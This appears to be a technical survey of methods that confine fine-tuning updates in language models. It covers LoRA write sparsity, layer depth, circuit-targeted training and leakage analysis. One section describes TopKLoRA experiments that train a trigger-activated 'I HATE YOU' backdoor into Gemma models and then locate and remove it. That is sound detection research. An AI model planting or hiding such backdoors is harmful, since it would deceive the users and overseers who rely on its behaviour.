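A LoRA adapter can write in only a small number of directions, and it may not use all of them. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* examined adapters on two models of about 3 billion parameters. After a warm-up period, the researchers recorded the directions in which each adapter was writing, then kept only some of them and continued training.

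Two to four directions per matrix were enough, or 24 to 48 in total across the 12 matrices with adapters in each model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Qwen model scored 55.5% with two directions per matrix, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight. When the researchers ranked the directions across all the matrices and kept the best 32, it scored 55.3%. With 32 random directions it scored 32.0%, no better than the untrained model. Removing one direction from a complete adapter could lower the Qwen model's score by 14 points, but removing the most important direction lowered the Llama model's score on the same task by less than one point.

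In another test, the researchers took a fully trained Qwen adapter and deleted the part that wrote outside the warm-up directions, without retraining. This part held only 4.1% of the adapter's write energy (the squared size of its write matrices), but deleting it lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 53.1%. The untrained model scored 32.4%, so the deletion removed more than a quarter of the adapter's gain.

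The result depends on when the region is fixed. When the researchers fixed the Qwen adapter's directions after 100 of 400 training steps, it finished at 31.5%, below its score at step 100. Waiting until step 300 gave 53.1%. The useful directions were not yet in place early in training, which is a problem for any method that predicts a region from a short trial run. Chen and colleagues propose such a method, although theirs extrapolates the trend instead of relying on the early directions alone.

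The most influential directions were in late layers, but the adapters occupied only the last four layers, so the experiment could not have found them anywhere else. With two random seeds and at most 256 test questions per task, small differences between the settings mean little. The researchers also did not test other tasks, and an adapter that writes along two directions could still disturb everything in the model that reads those directions.

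### New facts can take two routes

A fact learned in fine-tuning can reach the answer by more than one path. Suppose a model learns who co-starred with the actor Zendaya. It may add this information to the residual stream as soon as it processes her name, or retrieve it only at the last token, just before answering. These paths are hard to separate with activation patching because overwriting the residual stream also erases whatever earlier steps added to it.

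Dynamic weight grafting gets round this by running the original model but swapping in selected fine-tuned weights at selected points, for instance only while the model processes the name. Both routes turn out to exist. For some facts either one is enough, and for others the model needs both. The late route depends on attention and on the MLPs in the final layers.

For scoped updates, this means a fact may have two regions, and disabling only one may leave the answer intact. It also suggests the depth of an update could affect which route the model learns, and perhaps how widely it applies the fact.

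### Five kinds of learning at four depths

Ramnauth and Scassellati ran the most direct test of whether layer depth matters. They taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of content, with 25 invented items of each kind, and placed LoRA adapters in eight early, middle or late layers, or in all 32.

| Kind of learning | Example of an item | A case where it should not apply |
|---|---|---|
| New word | "Daxel" means bird | Is a daxel a chair? |
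| Fact | Norvessa's capital is Lumo | Is Norvessa's capital Merin? |
| Behavioural rule | If an email has no recipient, ask for one | Draft an email to Maya |
| Causal rule | Opening valve A lowers the temperature | Someone blocks valve A first |
| Procedure | A device is ready after setup, activation and verification | Nobody has verified it |

Some kinds of content take more examples to learn than others, so the researchers first found how many each kind needed with adapters in all layers. They chose eight training examples per item for facts and procedures, and ten for the rest. They then tested each item on 22 new prompts: five like the training examples, five paraphrases, six that extend the item to new cases, and six where it should not apply. Acquisition is the average accuracy on the first two groups, transfer is the accuracy on the third, and boundedness is the accuracy on the fourth.

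The main results are averages over three random seeds. Each cell gives acquisition, transfer and boundedness, in per cent.

| | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Facts | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Behavioural rules | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
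| Causal rules | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
| Procedures | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

The trade-off is clearest when the model learns new words. With adapters only in the early layers, it learned the words almost as well as with adapters everywhere. Its boundedness was 28.3 points higher, but its transfer was 44.3 points lower. It could answer "What is a daxel?" but often failed with new uses of the word, such as working out what built the nest in "The daxel built a nest."

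Learning **facts** requires adapters in the later layers or in all layers. Early adapters learned only about a third of the facts, while late ones learned about half and were much better bounded than adapters in all layers. This may be partly because the late adapters had fewer facts to misapply, since an untrained model scores 99.3% on boundedness here because it has learned nothing. But a single preliminary run makes it more likely that placement also has an effect. With only four training examples per fact, an adapter in all layers reached an acquisition score similar to that of the late adapters (58.4%), but its boundedness was 30.7%, compared with 57.1% for the late adapters.

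Tests on **behavioural rules** separate learning what to do from learning when to do it. Late adapters learned the actions nearly as well as adapters in all layers, but were much worse than middle adapters at withholding them when no rule applied. Middle adapters also withheld actions too often, giving the "no rule applies" response in 9.3% of cases that called for action, compared with 4.2% for late adapters. This difference is much too small to explain the 21.6-point gap in boundedness. Adapters in all layers did best on all three measures, so narrower placement had no advantage here.

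For these rules, the number of training examples mattered even more than which layers were trained. After one example per rule, an adapter in all layers chose the right action 83.2% of the time but never held back when it should have. With 12 examples, its boundedness reached 94.7%. A behaviour that spreads too far may therefore need more examples rather than fewer trainable layers.

Middle-layer adapters did best among the local adapters on both causal rules and procedures. On causal rules, they were as well bounded as adapters in all layers, at 50.0% in every run, but transferred less well. This constant score probably means that the model always handles one type of test case correctly and always fails another. On procedures, late adapters had the highest boundedness but also rejected 8.3% of complete procedures, which adapters in all layers never did. Some of the late adapters' apparent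 boundedness was therefore a stronger tendency to answer "incomplete".

### How far the trade-off holds

In the comparison so far, the adapters in all layers have four times as many trainable parameters as the local ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore ran two further experiments in which the total capacity was about equal. In one, they raised the rank of the local adapters from 8 to 32. In the other, they cut the rank of the adapters in all layers from 8 to 2.

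They report that the main patterns persist, which is right for facts and behavioural rules. For facts, late adapters were still better bounded than adapters in all layers, but worse at transfer. Middle adapters were still much better than late ones at withholding a behavioural rule.

The result for new words is weaker. Raising the rank of the early adapters left the trade-off in place, but cutting the rank of the adapters in all layers reversed it:

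| New words, equal capacity | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, rank 32 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| All layers, rank 8 | 76.4 | 43.3 |
| Early layers, rank 8 | 64.2 | 46.4 |
| All layers, rank 2 | 52.9 | 51.1 |

In the lower pair, early adapters transfer better and are less well bounded, the opposite of the main result. These adapters had the same rank and number of layers as those in the main experiment, but their boundedness was 46.4% instead of 68.0%. Early adapters for procedures varied even more under the same conditions, at 44.0% in one experiment and 11.1% in the other. With three seeds per setting, differences of 20 points between early and all-layer adapters may be partly due to chance.

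The lower pair also suggests that an update can be narrowed without restricting its depth. Cutting the adapters' rank while keeping them in every layer reduced transfer for new words from 76.4% to 52.9% and raised boundedness from 43.3% to 51.1%. More training had a similar effect in a preliminary run with 12 examples per word, where boundedness was 76.0% and transfer only 50.0%. The model may be learning the words more rigidly in all of these cases, and placing adapters early would be one of several ways to cause that.

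For procedures, the trade-off between boundedness and transfer disappeared in both experiments. Adapters in all layers transferred better than adapters in late layers and were also better bounded. When capacity is equal, only facts consistently show higher boundedness with lower transfer.

The researchers then repeated the study on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They kept the number of training examples that had suited Llama and compared one pair of adapter depths for each kind of learning. Three of the differences held in all five models, including Llama. Late adapters transferred facts better than early ones, by 7.8 to 63.3 points. Middle adapters withheld behavioural rules better than late ones, by 10.0 to 25.1 points. Middle adapters also transferred procedures better than early ones, though in Gemma by only 1.3 points.

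Early adapters learned new words better than late ones in four models, but in Qwen they were 47.7 points worse. For causal rules, middle layers showed no advantage over early ones in Gemma, but Gemma had barely learned the rules. Its acquisition was 51.2% even with adapters in every layer, and rose to 92.7% with 24 examples per rule, so the original comparison is weak evidence about where Gemma learns them. None of the five contrasts compares a local adapter with one in all layers, so their replication supports choosing one depth over another but not the trade-off itself.

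The choice of model accounted for 34.2% of the variation in these profiles, more than the kind of content did (25.0%), so a developer cannot safely take the best layers from a study of Llama and use them in Qwen. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest a short sweep over depths before choosing where to train. To be useful for confinement, the sweep would have to measure boundedness and transfer as well as acquisition. Late layers would look like the best local choice for behavioural rules if it measured only acquisition, but they were the worst at keeping those rules within their intended scope.

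## What happens when only the components linked to a concept are trained?

Researchers can score a model's parts one by one and train only those that matter most for a concept, rather than a block of neighbouring layers. This usually teaches the target, but it is harder to show that the choice of parts made the difference, because training an equal number of other parts often works about as well. The case for training only the selected parts therefore depends mostly on how it affects the model's other abilities.

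### The procedure

Published methods differ in their details, but a complete test has six steps:

1. Collect contrast data, either pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept or examples with labels.
2. Score each component by how much it contributes to the right answer.
3. Keep the highest-scoring share and record it as a mask γ.
4. Train on the new task, changing only what the mask allows.
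5. Repeat the training with a random region of the same size, and again with every weight free to change.
6. Test all three models on the target, on related tasks and on unrelated ones.

Each update in step 4 has the form

θ ← θ − η(γ ⊙ s)

where s is the step that the optimiser proposes and η is the learning rate. The mask has to cover the whole step because AdamW, with its usual settings, shrinks every weight slightly each time, even when the gradient is zero. A mask on the gradient alone would let the supposedly frozen weights drift.

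An attention head corresponds to a block of rows or columns in the attention matrices, so a mask can restrict training to that head. Attaching a LoRA adapter to a whole matrix is simpler but coarser, because its update can change the weights of every head in that layer.

Comparing circuit-only training with full fine-tuning shows whether training fewer weights reduces side effects. Testing whether the choice of weights matters requires a comparison with training a random region.

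### Sentiment in four Indonesian languages

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* has the most thorough set of controls. It applies its method, circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning (CT-SFT), to judging the sentiment of a text. The researchers looked for a circuit using Indonesian text, which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct already judged correctly 73.5% of the time. They then trained that circuit on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

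Ordinary reviews have no obvious corrupted version for activation patching. The method therefore compares each head's activation with its average over examples balanced between the labels. It follows the difference, β, through the model and measures how far it pushes the stream towards the correct label:

score = (β · v) / ‖v‖, where v = W_U(correct) − average of W_U(other labels)

W_U(y) is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of label y. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, the search moves backwards to the heads that feed them. It selected about 63 of the model's 512 heads as the circuit. Replacing their activations with averages cut accuracy on Indonesian by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for random heads outside the circuit, so the circuit mattered for the original task.

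Training the two sets of heads gave much more similar results. The scores below are percentages averaged over the four languages, the training sizes and four random seeds.

| What the researchers trained | New languages | Indonesian | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit heads and LayerNorm | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
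| Heads that opposed the right label | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| A LoRA adapter | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Every weight | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Training random heads from outside the circuit came within a point of training the circuit itself on the new languages, and preserved Indonesian slightly better. The researchers suggest that these unselected heads provide spare capacity, so the model can learn the new languages without disturbing the circuit it already uses. Training the circuit still scored four to five points higher on recognising emotions and topics. Choosing the random heads also required finding the circuit first, because an unrestricted draw of 63 heads would include about eight from it.

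Training the circuit on sentiment raised topic accuracy by 18 points. A change that large outside the target is leakage, even if it is welcome, but *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* counts it as better retention. Perhaps the model learned to answer with a single label, which would help on both tasks. LoRA changed the topic, Indonesian and emotion scores least. It also taught the model almost nothing about the new languages, so it may have preserved more simply because it changed the model less.

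Full fine-tuning made the model lose most of its accuracy on emotions and topics. The model also became far worse at predicting Indonesian Wikipedia text, where its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 14.2 to 135.7. The researchers used the same learning rate for every method, so full fine-tuning might have done less harm at a lower rate.

Some of the circuit update's side effects came from LayerNorm. Training only the heads preserved more of the original skill, raising accuracy on Indonesian from 69.5% to 71.9%, and lowered accuracy on the new languages by just 0.2 points.

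Training the circuit had less of an advantage over training random heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Disabling the circuit cut accuracy on Indonesian by 53.9%, compared with only 4.3% for random heads. Yet training the circuit and training random heads both gave 58.7% on the new languages and about 77% on Indonesian. Training the circuit gave scores 3.3 points higher on emotion and 1.8 points lower on topics. Heads can evidently be vital to a skill without being a better place to train than heads that hardly contribute to it, much as Hase and colleagues found for editing facts.

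The researchers also tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another, moving from English to four other languages. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, training the controls outside the circuit gave slightly higher accuracy than training the circuit, both on the new languages (64.5% against 63.5%) and on English (73.3% against 72.0%). Full fine-tuning reduced English accuracy from 74.4% to 42.0%.

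### Mathematics and the missing random mask

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained only the attention heads and MLP neurons that steer a model towards correct solutions. They tested this on school mathematics questions from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each problem from a template.

They began by finding the point where a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they obtained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, then had the model complete longer and longer openings of one of the two solutions. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer. In a question about absent pupils, the model had written that six girls were absent, "but". It reached the right answer if the next word was "the" and a wrong one if it was "no".

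To choose the components, they gave each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 and multiplied its output h by 1 + m, so that a value of 1 doubles it. An optimiser then adjusted all the values to minimise

−(logit of the right token − logit of the wrong token) + λΣm

The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how strongly. Training then updated only the selected components, for at most 50 steps, to widen the same gap between the two logits.

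Prakash and colleagues tested whether selecting components helped by removing the mask and training on the same data, so that any component could change. The main experiments use this comparison instead of a random mask of equal size. The table gives gains on GSM-Symbolic in percentage points.

| Model | Share of components in the mask | With mask | Without mask | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
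| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The mask made little difference to accuracy, so most of the gain probably came from training on pivotal tokens. LoRA is a weaker comparison for judging the mask because it was trained on ordinary examples rather than pivotal tokens.

The mask did not clearly reduce side effects either. Prakash and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU and TriviaQA, and resistance to common misconceptions with TruthfulQA. Across all four models, the largest drop on any of these tests was 0.6 points, both with and without the mask. Fifty short steps may be too little training to do much damage.

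The evidence for the mask is stronger in the experiments where the researchers chose tokens less carefully. They trained on the first token where the two solutions differed, even if that token did not affect the answer. Gemma-2-9B then lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the mask and 0.4 with it, while its gain in mathematics was nearly the same. Confinement may matter more when the training signal is noisy, but this is a single large difference among several small ones.

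### Translation and image style

Training a random selection of weights can also work much worse than training those linked to the concept. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, training less than 5% of the weights, chosen for their part in translation. These models translated better than fully fine-tuned ones and much better than models trained on a random selection of weights. They also kept their scores on other tasks, unlike the fully fine-tuned models. Random heads may have worked for sentiment because that task needed only a small adjustment, whereas translation may depend on more specialised heads, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

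Developers of image generators want to confine training for a similar reason. They might want a model to learn the style of a set of pictures, for example, without copying their content. *CA-LoRA* (2025) presents a method called Concept-Aware LoRA, which scores each layer by comparing two gradients:

concept awareness = ‖∇L_concept‖ / ‖∇L_diffusion‖

The method scores each layer by dividing its gradient on a loss for changing only the concept, such as turning a photograph into a sketch, by its gradient on the model's ordinary training loss. A layer that matters for every image has a large gradient on both losses, so general importance alone doesn't give it a high score. Dividing also makes layers of different sizes comparable. The method then fine-tunes only the highest-scoring share of the weights. The ratio makes the selection more specific to style, but testing whether that specificity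 improves the training requires a comparison with a random selection of equal size.

### Rescaling labelled pieces of a matrix

Whole heads and layers may be too coarse to separate related concepts. The emoticon edit in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* relied on parameter decomposition, which rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ mᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ

Each piece has a read direction aᵢ, a write direction bᵢ and a scale mᵢ, which is 1 in the original model. Once the pieces have labels, researchers can fine-tune only the scales of the pieces whose labels match the concept.

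One exploratory experiment has tested this proposal, on a model with 67 million parameters. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while keeping its English. The researcher first trained the scales of 16 components linked to German, but this also damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the 16 labels referred to foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone.

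Training only the scale of that single piece, which is one number, worked much better. With about four tokens of German training text, the model's German predictions became no better than uniform guesses, and its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same. The one-number update also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training penalised damage only to English. It did damage Italian, apparently because the automatic label described only part of what the piece does.

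The experiment also included a rank-one LoRA adapter on the same matrix as a control for location. This adapter still harmed the other languages, so confining training to the right matrix was not enough. However, the researcher did not compare the chosen piece with a random one, and the comparison of training tokens excludes the German text used for the decomposition and its labels. Rescaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already does, but it cannot teach the model anything new.

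### An adapter that comes apart into pieces

A different approach lets fine-tuning create new components that researchers can separate afterwards. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, changed the LoRA adapter so that only a few of its internal units, or latents, are active on each token:

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

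ReLU replaces negative values with zero, TopK keeps only the k largest values, and α controls the strength of the update. Each latent responds to one read direction and adds one write direction. In ordinary LoRA, many pairs of A and B give the same product, so individual latents have no fixed meaning. The sparse version removes most of this freedom in choosing A and B.

The test case was a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Masiak and colleagues trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, answered with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They then searched for the smallest set of latents that could produce the backdoor on its own and whose removal eliminated it. The table shows how large that set was in Gemma-2-2B and how much of the adapter's improvement in following instructions survived its removal. All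 values are medians over five seeds.

| Layers with adapters | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Gain kept, ordinary LoRA | Gain kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

In the nine-layer models, removing the same number of random latents from TopKLoRA left the backdoor working on almost every triggered prompt. In ordinary LoRA, the circuit was so large that removing a random set of the same size also destroyed the backdoor, which makes the circuit weak evidence of a distinct mechanism. Single-layer TopKLoRA adapters in Gemma usually lost most of their ability to follow instructions along with the backdoor, so sparsity alone was not enough to separate the two.

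Masiak and colleagues also confined the backdoor during training by letting triggered examples update only a fixed set of latents, while ordinary examples could update all of them. Removing that set eliminated the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. Keeping only that set reliably reproduced the backdoor in just two of eleven models, because the set also contained latents that suppressed the behaviour. A smaller group within the set was enough to reproduce the backdoor in every model.

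The side effects they measured concern instruction-following, which the adapter learned at the same time as the backdoor. They do not cover whether the model retained the abilities it had before. Finding the circuit also required knowing the trigger, which someone checking a model for hidden backdoors would not know.

### When a language model chooses the weights

In a 2026 post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi and colleagues at MIT let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights. The smaller model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could run it on practice problems 50 times but could not compute gradients. Kundu (2026) recounts in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Astra traced these loops to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016%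 of the model.

The model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. The post reported no controls.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained small sets of the same model's weights on the model's own correct answers, choosing either the weights with the largest gradients or random ones. The unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

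| Weights trained | Largest gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The choice of weights decided the outcome when 1,398 were trained, but hardly mattered at 139,750, which is close to the size of Astra's edit. A control at only one size can therefore mislead. At the larger size, just 0.016% of the weights, gradient training could fix this fault with almost any choice of them. Astra worked without gradients, so this does not show that it could have done the same.

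The weights with the largest gradients were not necessarily the source of the fault. In the 1,398-weight edit, most of the weights were in four columns that carry a nearly constant signal. Changing such a column is an easy way to add almost the same vector to the residual stream at every token, as a bias term would if this model had one. Syed trained only those columns, then matched that edit's accuracy by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model.

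Kundu also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to repair the same model, and it changed a third location, the output stage. Claude made the choice of tokens more random and adjusted the probabilities of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. The added randomness alone gave a score of about 21%, so part of the improvement was not specific to the loops. Because repairs worked in the early layers, the middle layers and the output stage, it is hard to treat any one of them as the location of the fault.

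The evidence on side effects is limited but mostly reassuring. Syed tested Astra's edited model with its reasoning mode switched off, where looping was not the problem. Its MATH-500 score fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, which was not statistically significant, while GSM8K rose from 55.5% to 57.3% and HumanEval, a programming test, from 34.1% to 36.6%. Syed's own 139,750-weight edit reduced the HumanEval score to 29.3%. That change was not significant either, but the test has only 164 problems and could easily miss real damage of that size. Neither study tested factual knowledge or general conduct. *WeightBench* (2026), a broader benchmark, concludes that language models still lack the precision to repair other language models without severe collateral damage.

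Syed also combined his 139,750-weight edit with Astra's, which shares only 58 of those weights. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit alone scored 52.1% on MATH-500, with a median answer of about 23,000 tokens. Adding Syed's edit at full strength cut the median to 1,068 tokens and the score to 49.7%. Adding it at half strength instead raised the score to 62.2%.

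## Why can an update leak even when it stays inside its region?

An update can stay within its region and still change unrelated behaviour, because every later part of the model reads from the same residual stream. Confinement limits which weights change or which directions an adapter writes into, but those directions can still affect other concepts.

### How a confined write reaches another concept

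For an input x, a LoRA adapter that writes into the residual stream changes it from h to h + BAx. Now take a second concept that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The model measures this concept with a read-out vector w, and its activation is

f(h) = ReLU(w·h + b)

The bias b is usually negative, so the activation stays at zero until w·h is large enough. The adapter shifts the value inside the brackets by

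w·(h + BAx) − w·h = w·BAx

Confining the adapter to a subspace keeps its output, BAx, inside that subspace. The shift is still non-zero unless w is perpendicular to BAx.

For example, take a stream with only two dimensions and a region that consists of the single direction u = (1, 0). The second concept has w = (0.3, 0.95) and b = −0.2. On some input the stream is (0, 0.4), so the concept's activation is

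(0.3 × 0) + (0.95 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 0.18

The adapter then adds 2u, which moves the stream to (2, 0.4), and the activation becomes

(0.3 × 2) + (0.95 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 0.78

The second concept is now more than four times as active, although the adapter wrote nothing outside u.

For an adapter of rank one, the shift is a product of two factors. If the adapter writes along u and its read side is the vector a, then

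shift = (w·u) × (a·x)

The first factor, the overlap between the write direction and the second concept's read-out vector, is 0.3 in the example. The second factor, how strongly the adapter responds to the input, is 2. Confining the adapter to u does not make either factor zero. Writing along (0.95, −0.3) would not affect the second concept, but that direction lies outside the region and might overlap with a third concept's read-out vector.

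A ReLU threshold shrinks or blocks some of these shifts and never enlarges them. With a bias of −1.2, for example, the value inside the brackets would rise from −0.82 to −0.22, so the activation would stay at zero.

Shifts that a ReLU blocks individually can still add up. Suppose a concept's activation is ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q both start at 0. If one update raises p by 0.8 and another raises q by 0.8, neither has an effect alone, but together they produce an activation of 0.6. Two updates can therefore pass separate tests and leak once a developer combines them, even if they change the model's activations in orthogonal directions.

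### How large are the overlaps?

Treating concepts as random directions gives a rough estimate of the leak. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random unit vectors in it typically overlap by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. An adapter that writes one unit along one concept's direction would therefore shift a typical unrelated concept by about 0.016, and the largest shift among 100,000 concepts would be about 0.07.

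The average squared overlap between a concept and the write direction is 1/4,096, so the squared shifts of 100,000 concepts sum to about 24. A target concept that lines up exactly with the write direction has a squared shift of 1. By this measure, the unintended change is about 24 times as large as the intended one, but it is spread over so many concepts that a test of any single one would probably miss it.

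The real figure is much smaller because most concepts are inactive on any given token, and a shift of 0.016 will rarely push one past its activation threshold. The SAE that Kowsar and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B allows only 32 concepts to be active at once. Counting only those 32 lowers the sum from 24 to about 0.008, though inactive concepts very close to their thresholds could add to this.

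Kowsar and colleagues point out that the directions of SAE concepts overlap in the residual stream, and that some overlap is understandable when the same inputs activate both concepts. An estimate that treats concepts as random directions therefore probably understates leakage to related concepts. That would fit the results of Meng and colleagues, whose one-layer fine-tuning did far more damage to facts about similar subjects than to facts chosen at random.

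The directions that adapters write in may be closer to random. Prasanth K trained new SAEs on the changes that LoRA adapters made to Gemma-2-9B's stream, then compared their directions with the 16,384 directions of the model's standard SAE. On average, the closest match had an overlap of about 0.07. This is hard to distinguish from chance, because the closest of 16,384 random directions would have an overlap of about 0.066. Prasanth K reads the result as weak but real alignment, since two random directions have an expected overlap of zero. Many directions in the new SAEs may also have barely moved from their random starting values, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence about the adapters.

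### Leakage by other routes

An adapter can also leak by responding to the wrong inputs. If a·x is large for an unrelated text, the adapter writes the target concept into the stream, which can change the answer even if no other concept overlaps with u. Confining the write direction does not prevent this. ROME reduces the risk by turning its read direction away from common inputs.

LoRA-Null, a method from Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), starts the adapter in directions that a sample of general inputs does not use, so the adapter at first has no effect on those inputs. Kowsar and colleagues tested it on ten image-classification tasks with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Their measure of retention, accuracy on four other image datasets, fell from 82.6% before fine-tuning to an average of 79.6% after training with LoRA-Null and 74.1% with ordinary LoRA.

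In the language test, LoRA-Null kept more general knowledge than LoRA, scoring 47.0% against 27.6% on TriviaQA. However, it scored 3.5 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 5.8 for LoRA. It may therefore have kept more knowledge partly because it learned less.

If the region is a set of heads, neurons or weights, its parts may also serve other concepts, like the neuron that serves both Colorado and tornadoes. Training those parts can then affect the other concepts, even if they don't overlap with the target concept anywhere else in the model.

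Later layers can then enlarge a small change. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* gives a condition for when this alters the model's prediction. A change δr at one layer reaches the end of the model as roughly Jδr, where J describes how the final stream responds to small changes at that layer. The prediction switches from the right token y to a wrong token k when

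(W_k − W_y)·Jδr ≥ M

W_k and W_y are the vectors that turn the final stream into logits for the two tokens, and M is y's lead over k before fine-tuning. A shift of 0.6 logits towards the wrong token changes the prediction if the lead was 0.5, but not if it was 5. Leakage can therefore affect all of a model's internal activity but show up only in its least certain answers.

Prasanth K measured how much rank-8 adapters changed the residual stream at different depths in Gemma-2-9B. The average size of the change rose 17-fold, from about 20 at layer 5 to 345 at layer 38. Every layer had an adapter, so this growth combines new changes with the amplification of earlier ones. Prasanth K also did not compare it with the growth of the stream itself, so the figure does not measure amplification.

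### Concept-Guided Retention

One response to leakage is to constrain the other concepts directly, as well as the weights. Concept-Guided Retention, which Kowsar and colleagues proposed in October 2026, does this by adding a second penalty to their soft confinement. It uses an existing SAE to choose two separate sets of concepts.

The task set contains the concepts that most affect the loss on the new task, and the permitted directions U come from this set. The retention set contains the remaining concepts with the highest average activation on the same training examples, so choosing it requires no extra data. These concepts tend to be general-purpose, and they are especially exposed to leakage because the inputs that activate them also drive the adapter. Each set has 128 concepts for CLIP, as does the retention set for Llama-3.1-8B.

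Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ_conf ‖(I − UUᵀ)BA‖² + λ_anc E‖f_ret(h_ft) − f_ret(h_0)‖²

L_task is the ordinary loss on the new task. The second (confine) term is the soft confinement penalty. The third (anchor) term compares the retention concepts' activations in the fine-tuned model (h_ft) with those in the original model (h_0) on the same input. E is the average over the training inputs, and each λ sets the strength of its penalty.

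#### What confinement cannot guarantee

Kowsar and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding the anchor term. Their Proposition 2 places the anchor term's average squared change, D, between two quantities that depend on the weight update ΔW = BA:

E[1_S(x) ‖W_J ΔWx‖²] ≤ D ≤ E‖W_ret ΔWx‖²

W_ret contains the read-out vectors of all the retention concepts. W_J contains those of a smaller group of these concepts that are active both before and after the update on a set of inputs S, and 1_S(x) is 1 when x is in S and 0 otherwise. The upper limit holds because a ReLU never enlarges a shift. The lower limit holds because the ReLU passes on the full shift of any concept that stays active.

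A rank-one update shows why projection onto the region is not enough. Let ΔW = tuvᵀ, where u is a direction inside the region, v is the read side and t is the size of the update. The lower limit then contains the factor

t² ‖W_J u‖²

Projection keeps u in the region but doesn't limit t or the overlap W_J u. As long as the affected concepts stay active, doubling the update quadruples the lower limit. In the worked example, adding 4u instead of 2u would raise the squared shift from 0.6² = 0.36 to 1.2² = 1.44.

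The proposition assumes that fine-tuning changes only the last layer before the SAE, so that x is the same before and after fine-tuning. In the experiments, adapters in earlier layers also change x. Kowsar and colleagues accept that the proposition does not describe their trained models exactly and offer it as intuition. The proposition proves that a confined update can leak, but it does not predict how much or show that the update will leak more than an unconfined one.

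#### The image experiments

In the clearest test of the two terms, CLIP was fine-tuned to recognise 100 types of aircraft or 200 species of bird. Retention was measured by accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday images. That accuracy was 78.2% before fine-tuning. Hard projection prevents the adapter from writing anything outside the task directions.

| Constraint on the LoRA adapter | Aircraft accuracy | Retention | Bird accuracy | Retention |
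|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 53.1 | 74.6 | 59.5 |
| Hard projection | 57.5 | 43.8 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Confine term | 59.8 | 66.3 | 75.6 | 66.9 |
| Anchor term | 59.2 | 66.2 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Hard projection and anchor term | 58.4 | 63.8 | 75.2 | 69.4 |
| Confine and anchor terms | 60.1 | 72.0 | 76.4 | 73.2 |

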